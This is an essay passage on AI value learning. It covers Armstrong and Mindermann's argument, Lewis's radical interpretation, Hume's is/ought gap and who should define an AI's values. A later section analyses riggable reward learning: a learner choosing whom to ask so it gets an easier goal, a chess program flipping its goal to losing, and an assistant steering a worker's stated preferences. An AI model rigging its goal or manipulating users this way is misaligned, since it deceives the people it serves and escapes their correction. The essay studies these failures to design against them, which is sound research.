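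Designers also have to decide whether θ can change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person have a new preference in every round and scores each round by that round's preference. By that measure, a worker who wants cake at noon and fruit in the evening is not mistaken either time, and an assistant should serve cake at noon. If θ had to stay the same all day, at least one of the worker's choices would have to be a mistake.

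### Learning a value or defining it

Armstrong claims that the assumption is part of the definition of what the person values, so the human model is not just a means of estimating something that exists independently of it. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, he compares two questions. The first is whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand.

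Nobody has searched space carefully enough to be sure about the teapot, but most people think the question has a definite answer. The football question is different because everyone knows all the relevant facts. Argentina won, according to the referee and the official record. Whether it was a proper victory depends on whether "victory" means the official result or a win within the rules, and further investigation won't settle which meaning to use.

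Armstrong thinks many papers on value learning treat wants like the teapot. They say that a person has a true reward R and offer a procedure P for finding it, when in most cases P is really a proposed definition of R. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, also describes values as something to be found. It concludes that the values behind a choice "can be recovered from the choice itself". That reasonably summarizes an inference within a model of how people choose, but Team A and Team B could both say it about the worker.

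When P gives a strange result, designers who believe in a true R will try to make P converge on it, perhaps by making P more rational. Designers who regard P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one for their purpose. They should consider, for example, whether they can accept a victory won by cheating that the referee missed, if they define victory by the official result, or a preference that the worker stated to please a colleague on a diet, if they define the worker's preference by the evening remarks.

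The advice is good, but the impossibility of inferring R from behaviour does not by itself show that R doesn't exist. A question can have an answer that nobody will ever discover. Armstrong points out that even a complete search of the solar system a century from now could not rule out a teapot that is there today, since it might have fallen into the Sun by then. To show that wants are like the football result, we need a reason to think that we could know all the relevant facts about the worker and the question would still be open.

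### The realist's reply

A moral realist holds that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion or definition. *Moral realism and AI alignment* describes a proposal based on this view, in which designers could program an AI to hold the correct moral system, whatever that is, rather than a particular theory such as utilitarianism. The assumption in a value learning algorithm would then be a hypothesis about moral facts, and it could be false.

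Armstrong answers that even if the realists are right, nobody has yet satisfactorily defined the true R, and it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined. This is a practical reply, and a realist could object that people improved thermometers before anyone had a good theory of heat. But thermometer makers could compare their instruments with each other and with events such as the boiling of water. Team A and Team B agree about every event that either could check. Realism gives them a reason to think that at least one team is wrong, but it doesn't help them find out which.

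It also matters whether the realist means a fact about what the worker wants or a fact about what would be good, since the two may differ. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it. They also discuss arguments that natural selection made some of our values unreliable guides. If those arguments are right, even a perfect estimate of what humans want could be the wrong target. Someone who accepts this needs to change the measure of success rather than improve the human model.

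### Lewis on what makes a desire someone's own

The philosopher David Lewis took a position between these two in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and asks what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. His question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how someone could find them out in practice.

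Lewis answers that common sense contains a theory of persons, whose principles limit which beliefs and desires one may ascribe to Karl. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to as far as possible, by our standards and allowing for his different evidence and training. The Rationalization Principle requires that his beliefs and desires give good reasons for what he does. In decision-theoretic terms, his action should be the one with the highest expected utility.

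For Lewis, these principles partly define what a desire is. A pattern counts as someone's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less satisfies these principles. The claim that nearly every human being has such a system is then an empirical one, and it is well confirmed. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-greedy explanation, in which the worker detests every choice they make, is not a serious rival to the explanation that the worker likes cake, because anyone who proposed it would be misusing the word "detest".

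Lewis therefore agrees with Armstrong that the principles define what they are about, but he leaves designers much less freedom to choose them. He argues that people share the concept of desire, so they must also share the principles that define it. A company that defined what people want as whatever they click on would be describing something other than desire.

The principles are less helpful in the office worker's case. Lewis lets desires vary over time, so we could say that the worker wants cake at noon and fruit at nine and in the evening. This satisfies the Rationalization Principle very well, but leaves open which desire an assistant should serve. If we insist on a single lasting desire, an interpreter who thinks health matters more may find that Charity favours fruit, while one who thinks people worry too much about health may find that it favours cake. Lewis foresaw the complaint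 that this relies on the interpreter's opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

Lewis also proposed a Manifestation Principle, which says that people's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say. He thought there should be a matching principle for desires but didn't quite see how to state it. Armstrong's assumption that expressions of regret are accurate is an attempt at something similar. It has trouble with politeness and context, which suggests why Lewis found such a principle difficult to state.

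Lewis refused to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. A proof that they could, he wrote, would show only that we hadn't yet found all the principles. Presumably he would have taken Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to show that fitting the behaviour is far too weak a requirement. Other philosophers accept that interpretation is indeterminate, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, implies that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

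But Lewis accepted a milder kind of indeterminacy, in which no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises fit about equally well. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The office worker may be a much less extreme case. If so, common sense rules out the absurd interpretations of the worker but leaves several sensible ones, and designers have to choose among them.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being. For value learning, this supports using what we know about other people to interpret one person. That knowledge might show that people who switch from fruit to cake at a counter usually do so for the same reason.

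*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* tries to make such an interpretation exact enough for a machine. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the human brains in it. The machine first looks for a decision algorithm that matches the structure of the brain's causal processes and gives the shortest account of its behaviour. Requiring this match should exclude planners that merely list a person's actions. But the designers must still specify what counts as a match, and in doing so they partly define what a value is.

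### From what is to what ought to be

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". This treats two steps as one. The first step goes from the worker's behaviour to "the worker wants fruit", which sounds like a description of the worker and, if Lewis is right, can follow from physical facts and the meaning of "want". The second goes from "the worker wants fruit" to "the assistant should order fruit", and this step clearly crosses Hume's gap. One can accept the first sentence and reject the second, for instance because the worker has asked the assistant not to interfere.

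A value learning algorithm makes the second step easy to miss because the assistant maximises whatever function the algorithm returns. The same function then serves as both a description of the worker's values and the machine's objective. The two steps cannot be completely separated, since Lewis's principle of Charity already refers to what Karl ought to desire. Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* openly combines radical interpretation with normative assumptions to explain why people with different moral opinions can still mean the same thing by "wrong".

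*The Specification Trap*, which also applies Hume's point to assistance games, notes that a single choice might express a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the machine. Its claim that no amount of behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity is too strong. A designer can often detect a misunderstanding by explaining the options again, and conformity by asking in private. Such tests leave open whether a whim or a commitment should count for more.

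Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that learning from people still requires moral evaluation. If a machine learns from an expert, someone has to decide who the expert is. If it learns from everyone's behaviour, someone has to decide whether to include people who behave appallingly. People's actions and beliefs can be mistaken, so a record of either does not establish what a machine should do.

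### What evidence can still show

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data held out from training. This test would show that a team was wrong to assume a steady taste for cake, but it would give Team A and Team B practically the same score, however many more lunches and morning orders it included. A model can even score well and give a useless answer, as happened in Shah and colleagues' maze experiments.

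If a hundred judges who know the worker's whole story say that the cake was a lapse, they probably share an assumption, and on Lewis's view such shared assumptions help determine what "want" means. Their agreement would be quite strong evidence that Team A is using the word as other people do. It would be weaker evidence that the assistant should order fruit, because the judges may all disapprove of cake.

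Another test is to ask the worker after they have lived with the result. Suppose the assistant orders fruit for a month and cake for a month, and someone other than the assistant then asks the worker about both at several times of day. If the worker prefers the fruit month every time, that counts against Team B's view. The test can also reveal that a policy suits the worker badly in ways nobody foresaw. But people adapt, so the worker might prefer whichever month came last. If they praise the cake month at noon and the fruit month in the evening, the test has only reproduced the original disagreement. Asking what the worker would say under ideal conditions doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone has to choose those conditions.

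### When the assistant can influence the answer

Asking the worker creates a further risk if the assistant decides when to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and its goal becomes whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 with the banker's goal but only 1 with the doctor's.

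Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". It asks the mother, because the goal she gives is easier to achieve. Now suppose that asking her reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever goal it ends up with. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet giving up reward to ask her is a waste by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. The child is choosing its own goal rather than learning it, since it knew her answer in advance.

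Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the learner's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. If a canteen assistant adopted the first preference the worker stated, and cake were easier to supply than fruit, the assistant would have the same incentive. It would ask at noon, when the worker would say they preferred cake.

The learner may also avoid asking. In one experiment, both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asks, its goal is the average of the banker and doctor rewards. If it goes straight for the banker's money, it expects 4.9, which is half of 10 minus a penalty of 0.1 for moving. It knows that asking would give it the doctor reward, under which taking the money scores −0.1. An agent that treated the mother's answer as already settled would have gone for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

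Checking that the learner can't shift the expected result isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to have the goal of its side losing instead. Either way, it has a one-half chance of wanting white to win, so the process is not riggable. But the program will reverse its goal, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

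The stronger requirement is that a learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world. The learner's actions can reveal those facts but can't change the goal. This treats the goal like the teapot, though it doesn't require a true reward function. For example, one could tell a machine to maximise the reward that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. That reward may be an arbitrary definition of value, but the machine can't alter it. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues fix this by referring to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the machine on.

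A canteen assistant could similarly aim for what the worker would have said in the evening if the assistant had never existed. It would then have no reason to ask at a convenient moment or to persuade the worker to change their answer. However, it would have to work out what would have happened without it, and it would ignore anything the worker came to appreciate because of its help. Armstrong and colleagues concede that uninfluenceable learning requires designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, and that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

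### Who should choose

The value definition problem is the question of what designers should aim to make an AI system pursue if they are trying to build one that does what people want. The possible answers differ in directness, or how much of the definition designers settle themselves rather than leave to others. The most direct answer is for designers to write the utility function. A less direct answer is to choose an ethical theory, such as one that adds up everyone's satisfied preferences, and let the machine learn the preferences. An even less direct answer is to define values as whatever people would want after a long process of reflection. The least direct is to tell the machine to "be nice" and leave the rest to it.

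A direct answer gives designers more control over the future, but also more chances to make a lasting mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours leaving as much of the reasoning as possible to a superintelligence, since its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours. But an instruction can be too indirect to be useful. If the instruction is "Be nice", designers still have to work out how to make a machine understand and follow it.

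Shah also leans towards the indirect end, but he would leave the question to future people instead of giving the machine a particular mechanism for finding values. In one future he sketches, AI systems help their operators with whatever they want, scarcity ends, and society then works out what it cares about. He answers the objection that this too is a decision about who decides by saying that it need not be a large one.

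This seems right for the largest questions, such as what kind of civilisation people should want in a thousand years, but it doesn't help an assistant decide what to order for lunch. The AI systems in Shah's sketch have to work out their operators' values long before society has finished thinking, so someone has to choose between Team A's assumption and Team B's before the assistant places its first order. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* raises the same difficulty for a society that tries to settle its ethics by vote, since people may say they want different things depending on how someone asks them.

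Gabriel gives another reason to doubt that the choice can wait. The way engineers build a system may limit which values they can load into it. This counts against what Gabriel calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values we like later. For example, reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits theories that aim at the greatest total happiness better than theories in which people have rights that no total can outweigh. Because people disagree about morality and probably will continue to, Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse.

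For a personal assistant, a fair arrangement might let the worker decide which of their own judgements the assistant should trust, with a default that the developer has published. The worker would also need to be able to change the rule, since *The Specification Trap* argues that the danger lies in specifications that stop responding to the people and circumstances they govern. But Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies here, because an assistant whose goal depends on the worker's next revision has a reason to influence that revision. The easiest ways of doing so would be removed if the worker revised the rule on dates the assistant doesn't choose, using questions it didn't write. The assistant could still have influenced the worker's judgements by making everyday choices for them, such as what to have for lunch, in the months before the revision.
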